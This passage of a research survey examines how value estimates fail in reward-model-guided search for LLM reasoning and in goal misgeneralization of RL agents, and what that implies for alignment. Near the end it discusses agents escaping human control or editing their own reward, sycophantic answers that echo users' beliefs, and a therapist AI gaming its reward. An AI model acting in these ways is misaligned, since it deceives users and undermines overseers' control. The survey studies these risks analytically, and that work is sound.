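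4. The search repeats the selection after every step until the b solutions are complete.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the search discards 56 partial solutions at every step and never returns to them.

Scoring models come in two main kinds. A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether a step is correct. An outcome value model predicts how likely the language model is to reach the right answer from the current partial solution. A PRM should score a restatement of the problem highly because the step is correct, even though it makes no progress toward the answer. A small error that the language model usually corrects should get a low score from a PRM and a fairly high one from an outcome value model.

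The distinction is less clear in practice. Math-Shepherd, a public dataset for training PRMs, labels each step automatically by checking whether continuations from it reach the known answer. A PRM trained on these labels partly predicts eventual success.

### More candidates and higher errors

Scoring more candidates gives the search more chances to find a good step, and more chances to find a bad one with an inflated score. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate when the harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This is the same bias that Thrun and Schwartz found in Q-learning. It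 reaches Δ when

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

This limit is about 2.6 candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scoring model therefore allows a much wider search. The limit is conservative, because real problems often have several good candidates and beam search keeps more than one.

Dalal and colleagues tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One version of the search scored candidates by the language model's own confidence in its text, and the other scored them with a PRM. At width 4, the search kept four partial solutions and continued each in four ways. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single unguided solution.

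| Language model | Width 4, scored by own confidence | Width 4, scored by a PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The PRM was accurate enough to help at this width. The experiment did not show the width at which it stops helping, because a single run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on one processor.

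### When repeated sampling finds more solutions

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes independent solutions without guidance. It tests two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. It measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete solution is correct.

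With one solution per problem, guided search was clearly better than repeated sampling, and a PRM raised coverage on GSM8K by more than 20 percentage points. But repeated sampling improved faster as the number of solutions grew. With 32 solutions, its coverage was about 5 points higher than that of PRM-guided search on GSM8K and nearly 30 points higher on MATH.

The next table shows guided search's lead in coverage, in percentage points, for one of the models on the harder MATH problems. For the rows marked "left out", the training data contained no problems of that level.

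| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, left out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, guided search solved fewer problems than unguided sampling, even though it considered 256 candidates at every step. Its solutions share their early steps, so one bad selection can make all of them fail. If an unguided attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is about 97%. But if a guided search discards every good first step on 30% of problems, its coverage cannot exceed 70%, however many solutions it completes.

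The outcome value model's deficit grew when the training data left out the level being tested, from 19.3 to 25.8 points at Level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 points at Level 5. This fits the idea that value estimates are worse in unfamiliar situations, but the language model that wrote the solutions had not trained on that level either, so the value model may not account for the whole change.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the language model complete each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They counted a partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with an outcome value model, at some step the language model produced valid candidates but the search kept none of them. In the rest, the search had no valid candidate to keep. These shares are approximate because a few completions can miss a partial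 solution that could still succeed. If its chance of success is 5%, all 16 completions will fail 44% of the time.

A search can lose its valid candidates because the value model scores bad steps too high or good steps too low. The experiment did not separate these cases, so it shows that the ranking was wrong but not that overestimation was the cause. Low scores for good steps are particularly harmful in beam search, which never returns to a discarded step.

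Choosing candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, made the search 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more likely to keep a valid one. The gains were largest on the difficulty levels left out of training.

Coverage is the right measure only if something can pick out the correct solution. If a learned model has to do this, accuracy may be far below coverage. But *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compared the accuracy of final answers and still found that tree search guided by a PRM did no better than best-of-N sampling, even though it used more computation. The PRM's estimates of eventual success became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, though its scores were more reliable for finished solutions than for partial ones.

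### Correct steps that lead nowhere

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), Fadeeva, Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of score directly. They used one PRM to score the correctness of each step and retrained a copy of it to predict eventual success. Both models were trained on MATH problems, so the other four benchmarks in the table were outside their training domain. The table shows the accuracy of a small Qwen model, in percent.

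| Method | MATH | Olympiad problems | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided solution | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Majority vote over 25 solutions | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search, eventual success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Random selection with both scores | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 |

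Beam search guided by step correctness improved accuracy in mathematics, but in the other subjects it did worse than a single unguided solution. One reason may be that it favored safe steps that made no progress. It generated about 60% more text than beam search guided by predictions of eventual success.

The best method in the table accepts each proposed step at random, with a probability based on the product of the two scores. It generates five solutions independently and takes a majority vote over their answers. Because it does not always choose the highest-scoring step, an inflated score does not determine all five solutions.

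Smaller tests with different amounts of computation confirmed that search benefits less from extra computation on unfamiliar subjects. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH as its budget grew, but its accuracy on olympiad and science questions began to fall once it kept three to five partial solutions.

### Measuring the scoring model's uncertainty

A PRM may also be unreliable in a familiar subject if the language model it scores writes differently from the one that produced the PRM's training data. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, tried to detect such cases with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and this method keeps doing so afterward while running the network several times on the same input. If the scores vary widely, the training data probably did little to determine them. The method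 takes much less computation than training an ensemble but, like an ensemble, cannot reveal an error common to all the scores.

In one beam search, the process reward model (PRM) scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of the score was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one (variances of 0.032 and 0.001). Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would give 0.67 and 0.73, so a pessimistic search would choose the correct step. Adding one standard deviation instead would increase the wrong step's lead.

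Song and colleagues also analyzed how such mistakes accumulate. If the search encounters an unfamiliar candidate with probability ε at each of T steps, then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ, the expected loss is at least TερΔ. This lower bound is proportional to the number of steps, and with 20 steps, ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, it is 10 percentage points.

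A search that averages the scores of K versions of the process reward model at step t and adds a bonus of √(2 ln t/K) has a better proven bound. If K grows in proportion to t, the total loss is at most on the order of ε√(T ln T), which grows more slowly than the number of steps. The bonus follows the same principle as an exploration bonus, whereas offline methods use pessimism.

In this proof, however, all candidates at a step get the same bonus, so it cannot change their ranking. The improvement comes from averaging and from assuming that the average over all versions of the PRM equals the true value, which rules out systematic overestimation.

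The practical method, UATS, favors uncertain steps only when choosing which ones to score again. It runs the PRM seven times on each candidate. If the scores vary a lot, it adds a bonus to their average and compares the result with the best average among the more certain candidates. A candidate that comes close gets more runs. The updated averages then determine how many continuations each candidate receives. This can save a correct step that got a low score because of its unusual wording.

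Running the same PRM again makes its average score more precise but does not show whether that average is right, whereas trying an uncertain action reveals the real outcome.

UATS nevertheless improved accuracy. The table gives averages over 15 combinations of language model and PRM, with 4 to 256 candidate solutions, on 500 MATH problems and the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 |
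|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA, the best earlier method | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS with fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS with learned settings | 72.4% | 17.4% |

All methods had the same computing budget, including the time for repeated scoring. When Song and colleagues removed the uncertainty estimates from the version with learned settings, its accuracy on MATH fell by 3.3 to 5.6 points in three combinations. This suggests that the estimates contain useful information, even though the theory's assumption of unbiased scores is doubtful.

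Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, take a pessimistic approach. They assume that the PRM makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, so a search that keeps several near-copies risks being wrong about all of them at once. Their method chooses the set of candidates with the highest value of

sum of scores − B√(sum of similarities)

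where the similarities run from 0 to 1 and cover every pair in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. B reflects how large the PRM's errors might be.

Suppose the search can keep two of three candidates. The first two are nearly identical and score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third is unrelated to them and scores 0.80. With B = 0.2, the near-identical pair is worth 1.78 − 0.2 × √4 = 1.38. The first and third together are worth 1.70 − 0.2 × √2, or about 1.42, so the search keeps the first and third. This method improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings, without further training.

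### Small errors in long solutions

Joo and Klabjan also point out that a search without backtracking must keep at least one good candidate at every step. If it has a 2% chance of losing its last good candidate at each step, it has only a 36% chance of still having one after 50 steps.

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show that much milder errors can also build up, even when each value estimate is wrong by at most a factor of 1 + ε. They study a program that picks each next step at random, with probability proportional to the language model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the result. With exact values, the program produces every correct solution in the right proportion.

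In their example, the language model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. The letters *a* and *b* are equally good, but the value estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is *a*. At ε = 0.05, the program therefore writes *a* with probability 1.05/2.05, or about 51.2%, instead of 50%.

Over 400 letters, this adds about 5 a's to the expected 200. The number of a's in a correct sample has a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is still hard to notice. But the shift grows in proportion to the length H, while the random variation grows only with √H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the actual and correct distributions is at least a constant times ε√H, until it reaches a constant level. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two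 distributions give to any event.

| Length | ε√H at ε = 0.05 | Approximate distance in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.78 |

At length 400, ε√H equals 1, but the distance is only 0.19 because the bound contains a constant smaller than 1. Every string is still correct because the program never writes a c, so the error changes only how often each correct string appears.

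In another of their examples, the value estimate lags one step behind, so it reflects every step except the latest. It therefore gives all possible next steps the same value, and a program that only moves forward does no better than the unguided language model. One step later, the estimate shows whether the previous step was good, but the program can no longer change that step.

At each partial solution, the VGB algorithm either adds a step or deletes the latest one. The weight for adding a particular step is the language model's probability for it times the estimated value of the result. The weight for deleting the latest step is the estimated value of the current partial solution.

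Suppose a partial solution is worth 0.4 but has an estimate of 0.8, and the estimates for its continuations are accurate and average 0.4. The inflated estimate doubles the weight for entering this partial solution. Once there, VGB goes back with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3 instead of 1/2. Over a long run, the extra visits and returns cancel out. If an exact check replaces the estimate for finished solutions, VGB therefore produces them in nearly the right proportions, however long they are.

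Without an exact check, VGB cannot remove the error completely, but it stops the error from growing with the solution's length. This takes more computation, because the number of moves needed to produce a finished solution grows roughly with the cube of its length, or with the square in an improved version. For a 400-step solution, the square is 160,000.

The experiments covered smaller tasks than competition mathematics. With a trained value network on the letter task, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than the forward-only program, and its advantage grew with length. On a task with nested brackets, no setting of either of two simpler methods gave results both more accurate and more varied than VGB's. Rohatgi and colleagues note that these benefits mostly required more computation.

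### Exact checkers in place of learned scores

DeepSeek-AI (2025) tried both process reward models (PRMs) and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but abandoned both. It described three problems with PRMs. General reasoning does not divide clearly into steps. Automatic labels for steps were not good enough, and human labels would take too much work. A language model trained against a PRM also learns to exploit its errors, so developers have to keep retraining the PRM.

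Tree search had worked in Go, but text allows far more continuations than a board game. When DeepSeek-AI limited the number of continuations the search could explore, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value model that was hard to train. DeepSeek-AI considered process reward models (PRMs) useful for ranking finished answers, but for training on reasoning problems it used rewards that a program could compute by comparing an answer with the known one or by running code against tests.

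Learned scores are still useful alongside such checks. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) write in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* that leading language models increasingly generate many candidate solutions, rank them with a learned score that takes little compute, and send only the most promising to a checker that takes more. The checker might run hidden tests on a program or verify a proof, and the search ends only when a candidate passes.

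If a candidate must pass a check before it is accepted, an inflated score wastes a check instead of producing a wrong answer. Suppose that generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One candidate in five gets a high score and passes half the time, while the rest pass 1% of the time. On average, finding a candidate that passes would take about 102 units if every candidate were checked, and 30 if only those with high scores were.

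Dughmi and colleagues prove that the strategy that uses the fewest resources is to check a candidate whenever its chance of passing exceeds a fixed threshold, which is one in three in this example. In practice, these chances aren't known in advance, so their algorithm, ADAP, starts with a few candidates and checks and gradually increases both. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected resource use is at most 154 times the minimum.

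In practice, ADAP solved the same problems as a method with a fixed number of candidates and checks, but with 2.9 times less work on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming. The comparison included only problems for which the language model had produced at least one correct solution. If scores aren't reliably related to correctness, the work required can be much greater, because correct candidates with low scores may go unchecked for a long time.

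Exact checkers also have limits. Matching a known answer works in training and on benchmarks, but a user with a new problem usually has no answer to match. A program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not express what its author meant.

Most checkers also evaluate only finished work. A proof checker can confirm that each step of an unfinished proof is valid, which is the task of a PRM, but it cannot determine whether the steps are leading toward a complete proof. A search that must choose among partial proofs still needs to estimate how likely each one is to succeed, and that estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar cases.

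## What overestimation implies for instrumental value in new situations

An agent that has learned that a kind of state is useful may also value it where it is useless. For example, suppose an agent learns to pick up keys because they open doors with rewards behind them. If it later enters a building where every door is already open, its value network may still assign high value to the keys, and the agent will then waste time collecting them.

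The offline experiments show that value networks often greatly overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. This error could lead an agent to overvalue a lamp or a chair just as easily as a useless key. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that agents will overvalue the particular things that used to be useful.

### Arbitrary errors and structured generalization

If the network's errors for the objects in the new building are independent, the agent will choose whichever object happens to have the highest estimate. An agent with different initial weights would probably choose another object. If the network instead gives the key a high estimate because it resembles keys that led to rewards, most agents with the same training will make the same mistake.

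The Hopper and Atari experiments mainly show arbitrary errors. In the tandem experiments, two networks trained on the same data from different initial weights often gave the highest value to different actions. The distinction between arbitrary error and generalization isn't sharp, because a network that extends a trend in motor force to the edge of the allowed range is also generalizing, and many networks do this in the same way. But the network assigns high values to extreme commands because of how it extrapolates, not because those commands had been useful.

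Arbitrary errors usually make an agent clumsy, like a robot that falls over after a violent motor command, but structured generalization can leave its skills intact. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else.

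They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function R:

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the prior probability of R. The other is a mixture of fixed rules that pursue nothing. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but the goal-seeking mixture makes the path more probable. In a small grid, an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-seeking. An agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 7%. The calculation is impractical in large environments, and it describes only behavior, so it cannot show why the agent seeks the wrong thing.

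### Missing coins and useless keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games with automatically generated levels, then tested them on levels where the reward had a different relation to some other feature. The agents learned with PPO, which uses a critic to help train an actor, and did not learn during the tests.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
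| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran to the right end and ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

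Keys and Chests bears most directly on the question about instrumental value. Only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. In training, keys were scarce, so every key was useful. In the test levels, half of the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

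If a chest gives a reward of 1 and a key typically opens one ten steps later, the key is worth about 0.90 at γ = 0.99. When chests are plentiful, a network can predict this value without representing how many chests remain. In a test level, an agent that already holds enough keys gains nothing from another one, but the network may still estimate its value at 0.90. If the agent detours for the extra key and reaches the last chest 20 steps later, it loses about 18% of that chest's value.

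Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's value estimates for 950 CoinRun images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An agent that has run past the coin and will not turn back has no more reward to collect, so the high estimate at the end is an overestimate. The error is also structured, because it occurs where the coin was during training.

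The critic's overestimate did not necessarily direct the agent, because PPO uses the critic only to train the actor, which then chooses actions alone. To compare the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases. Apparently, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An actor could therefore pursue the wrong thing even if its critic were accurate.

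More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels led to a large improvement. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere. The cheese maze needed more variety, as agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

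Rare exceptions may not be enough to correct the agent, because ordinary training maximizes average reward. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can keep such a mistake even when its average reward is nearly optimal. It proposes minimizing the agent's largest shortfall on any level, so that exceptions matter however rare they are. In grid worlds, training methods based on this idea were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always produce the intended policy.

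*CoinRun* (2023) describes a remedy in which the agent keeps learning in the changed levels without receiving rewards, forms two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and lets a human choose between them.

### Which features carry over

Some of these results could be peculiarities of a few games. Brown and Young (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, some on one object and others on two objects in succession. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes for each pair. The pairs included a color and two shapes that no agent had seen.

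Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, so the choices might have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A score difference of 1 then corresponds to a 73% preference. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were therefore mostly consistent and depended on features that the objects shared with earlier goals.

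A designer who knows that generalization is structured still doesn't know which features matter. Shape usually influenced these agents more than color, but the agent trained on yellow lines usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. The networks, the images or the particular shapes may explain this, so a designer would have to test each system.

The agents trained on two objects also kept some preference for features of the first after three million training steps on the second. This preference persisted because the second set of mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents never reached the old object and never learned that it no longer gave reward. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that experience corrects wrong values.

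### Rewards that the agent cannot see

An agent can also visit a state many times without learning what it is worth. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study tasks where the agent sees its rewards only some of the time. Their example is a robot that waters plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but a monitor reports these rewards only in the left half of the room. The robot trains a reward model on what it sees there and uses the model's predictions everywhere.

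When both halves contained the same kind of plant, the robot watered both halves equally well. The reward model's mean squared error was 1.004 times as high in the right half as in the left. The task required structured generalization, because the robot could not have learned what to do in the right half without it.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus gives a reward of −1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants and never saw the penalty. The error in the right half was more than two billion times the error in the left, mainly because the model was almost perfect on the left. The squared error on the right can hardly exceed 4, which is its value when the model predicts 1 and the truth is −1.

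In another version, the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti on the left, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. The robot received each object as three numbers, with (1, 1, 0) for ordinary plants and (0, 1, 1) for cacti.

| Object | Code | Average waterings per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, visible rewards | (1, 1, 0) | 3.28 |
| Ordinary plants, hidden rewards | (1, 1, 0) | 4.13 |
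| Unfamiliar plant | (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 |
| Unfamiliar plant | (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar plant | (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar plants | (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

Between plants and cacti, only plants have a 1 in the first position and only cacti have a 1 in the last. The code (1, 0, 0) has the feature that predicted reward and neither of the features of a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this made it look like a "super-plant". However, the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from 0.8 to 8.0, so the 30 training runs must have differed widely, and chance apparently still affected how strongly the robot responded to the code.

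Mohammedalamen and Bowling got better results with a more cautious robot. They trained 500 reward models, repeatedly drew ten of them, and improved the robot's policy according to the one or five that predicted the least reward for it. This cut watering of the (1, 0, 0) plant by about 80%, while ordinary plants got slightly more water than before. The models' predictions for the unfamiliar plant thus varied enough for pessimism to work, even though most of the error was structured.

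### A wrong forecast or a goal in itself

An agent might collect spare keys because it predicts that they will lead to a reward, or because having keys is its goal. The behavior can look the same until the agent finds out that the keys lead to nothing. That experience should lower a mistaken prediction and end the behavior, but it gives the agent no reason to stop if having keys is the goal.

The reward function defines what the agent learns to pursue, and a Q-value is a forecast of that reward. If the reward function itself gives reward for keys, accurate Q-values for obtaining them will be high, and more experience will confirm those values.

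*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how reward functions can come to assign reward to things that are only means to an end. People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy, and an assistant that learns from this choice may infer that the person enjoys vegetables.

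Standard methods learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behavior, and assume that people compare only the rewards within the clips. Suppose that people also consider the value of the state where each clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward for each state equals its value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

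Their example of the consequences has three states: the common state, the means and the end. The agent waits in the common state, where the reward is 0, and at each step it has a small probability ε of moving to the means. The reward at the means is −1, and from there the agent can either stay or go to the end, where it receives a reward of M and returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the means yields −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the means is valuable because it is one step from the end. Its value relative to the common state is about 97, compared with 99 for the end. The table shows what happens if some of this value gets into the reward function.

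| Reward function | Reward at the means | Average per step, completing rounds | Average per step, staying at the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.97 | −1 |
| True reward, except 5 at the means | 5 | 1.03 | 5 |
| 97% true reward, 3% value | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Value only | 97.1 | 1.92 | 97.1 |

An agent that maximizes any of the last three will stay at the means forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step. With these numbers, a share of just over 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

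The effect requires an end that the agent can't reach often and a means where it can stay indefinitely. The proof covers only the three-state example, but the paper describes a similar case in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high on the ladder, and completing the level would have ended the game.

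Some rewards for progress are harmless. Marklund and colleagues cite work showing that an agent can use each action's advantage, its Q-value minus the value of the state, as a reward without changing the best policy. An action that merely keeps the agent in a state that is useful only as a means to its goal has a negative advantage, so the agent receives a negative reward for staying there.

This work shows how an error in the reward function can make an agent treat a means as an end, but it does not show that ordinary value learning does so. If the reward function is correct and only the Q-value for the means is too high, the agent receives a reward of −1 every time it stays, which lowers the estimate.

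### How far continued learning corrects such values

An agent that keeps learning tends to correct an overestimate by acting on it, which makes the situation familiar. A robot that overvalues keys might therefore collect a few dozen and then stop. On this view, wrong values in new situations mostly waste effort temporarily. The fine-tuning experiments support this for many simulated tasks, although bootstrapping can delay the correction.

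Some plans leave no opportunity to learn from the outcome. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, discusses agents that plan using a learned value function. If such an agent copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward function, updating the value function afterward is too late.

Avoidance also prevents an agent from correcting its learned values. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would be highly rewarding in the moment, but its learned value is low, so they never have the experience that would raise it. Some people with an addiction even take medication that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing the reward function to match the learned value. Avoidance mostly preserves underestimates, since an agent tends to try options it overestimates,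 but an inflated value for a safe alternative could also keep the agent from trying what it avoids.

The robot with the cacti is a less dramatic exception. It watered them repeatedly and did nothing irreversible, but it never saw the penalty, so it could not learn from the mistake. The same could happen wherever rewards depend on human judgment and people cannot tell whether the result was good. A reward function that rewards means rather than ends is worse, because each visit confirms the error. An agent whose weights are frozen, such as KataGo, also learns nothing from its losses.

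The argument is therefore convincing when an agent keeps learning, gets accurate rewards and can recover from its mistakes. It is much weaker for a single decision with permanent consequences, where a wrong value would matter most.

### What a critic values far from its training data

In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade (2026) regards this as a central difficulty of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Skade considers an agent in which one network predicts the consequences of a plan, a critic rates them, and the agent searches for the highest-rated plan. In training, the critic only has to rank the options available there. A much more capable agent would have many more options, including ways to escape human control, and nobody could safely test how the critic ranks these new options.

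Skade uses honesty as an example. Suppose people reward a chatbot for answers that seem honest. The critic could learn to favor answers that match what the system represents as true, or answers that match what the user believes. These are the same answers whenever the user is right. When the user is wrong and cannot tell, the answer that matches the user's belief earns more reward, so the second pattern predicts reward better. It is probably also about as easy to learn. Skade thinks a real critic might contain a messy collection of such patterns, which work well together in training but have no simple description.

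This argument combines the two kinds of error. The critic's values generalize in a structured way that differs from the intended goal, and a search over many new plans then finds the ones where the difference is greatest. Experiments support both parts. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the end of the level even without the coin, and offline agents readily find actions that their critics overrate.

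The danger Skade describes requires an agent that predicts consequences well in new situations while its critic ranks those consequences badly, and the evidence for this combination is weaker. It is possible, because different training signals shape the two networks, but none of these experiments tested it in a highly capable system. In the offline experiments, agents that pursued inflated values usually failed at their tasks rather than carrying out effective plans for some other goal. A plan with many skilled steps requires accurate predictions at each step, and an agent whose values were wrong everywhere could not complete it. The actor in CoinRun also shows that an agent can pursue something other than what its critic values.

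### Whether unfamiliar states look average

Predictions for very unfamiliar inputs often move toward an average, as Kang and colleagues found for image and text networks. If value networks did the same, an agent would assign a roughly average value to a very unfamiliar state, and would choose it only if every other option looked worse than that. Overvaluing means to an end would then be a problem only in situations that still resemble the training data.

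The experiments on goals do not fit this picture. The CoinRun critic gave high values to the ends of levels with no coin, the maze agents had consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, and the watering robot treated one unfamiliar plant about like a familiar one. However, all these tests kept most of the scene the same and either moved an object or recombined its features. They show that values don't become bland after such changes, but not what happens in situations that share almost nothing with training.

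Moderate changes to a situation probably matter most for instrumental value. A building with open doors still contains recognizable keys, so the learned association between keys and value can apply. If a state is so strange that the network recognizes nothing in it, there is no particular reason to expect the network to assign it the value of a key.

### Language models without a critic

Many language models learn without a critic, a network that estimates future reward. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Without a critic, there are no value estimates for bootstrapping to inflate or for the model to learn to exploit. Most findings about extrapolation error therefore do not apply directly to these models unless developers add a value model to guide the search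 for answers.

Structured generalization doesn't need a critic at test time. The CoinRun actor ran past the point its critic valued most, and Brown and Young measured the preferences of policies. A language model that has often succeeded by first getting wide access to files might do the same when asked to correct a typo. The maze agents are a limited guide, though, because they were small networks trained from scratch with a critic, while a language model has read about many situations in which keys are useless and may recognize them.

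Byrnes and Skade argue that current language models get much of their behavior from human text, so conclusions about agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning may not carry over to them. Skade expects the influence of human text to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. In the Substack version of the post, Skade adds that language models also have a disadvantage, because their training mixes values with abilities. A model may therefore act in ways that helped it solve coding problems instead of ways that help the user.

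The self-correction argument does not cover a deployed language model with frozen weights. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* points out that these models receive no reinforcement-learning reward in deployment, apart perhaps from occasional user ratings. A model can still change course during a task when it reads that a step achieved nothing. But its weights stay the same, so it may take the same useless step in the next task.

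Rewards that treat means as ends cause problems with or without a critic. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained with a reward function learned from choices between professional therapists' transcripts. In real therapy, a patient might resist washing their hands for one minute, then for increasingly long periods. If the learned function rewards each short success, the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

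### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An extended version of Keys and Chests could show which explanation is right. Researchers would train many agents, with different initial weights, in levels where every key opens a chest and where tokens are as common as keys but never affect the reward. In the test levels, the chests would already be open, the reward would be somewhere else, and a few objects would be new to the agents. The researchers would compare the critic's estimate for picking up each object with the reward that actually followed, and count how often the agents picked it up. Finally, they would let the agents continue to learn.

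| Explanation | What the agents overvalue in the test levels | What happens when learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary error | Different objects in different agents | Values fall for the objects that the agents try |
| Structured but wrong forecast | Keys, in nearly all agents | The value of keys falls and the agents stop collecting them |
| Reward function that pays for keys | Nothing by its own standard, but all agents seek keys | The agents go on collecting keys |
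| Return to an average | No kind of object in particular | Little changes |

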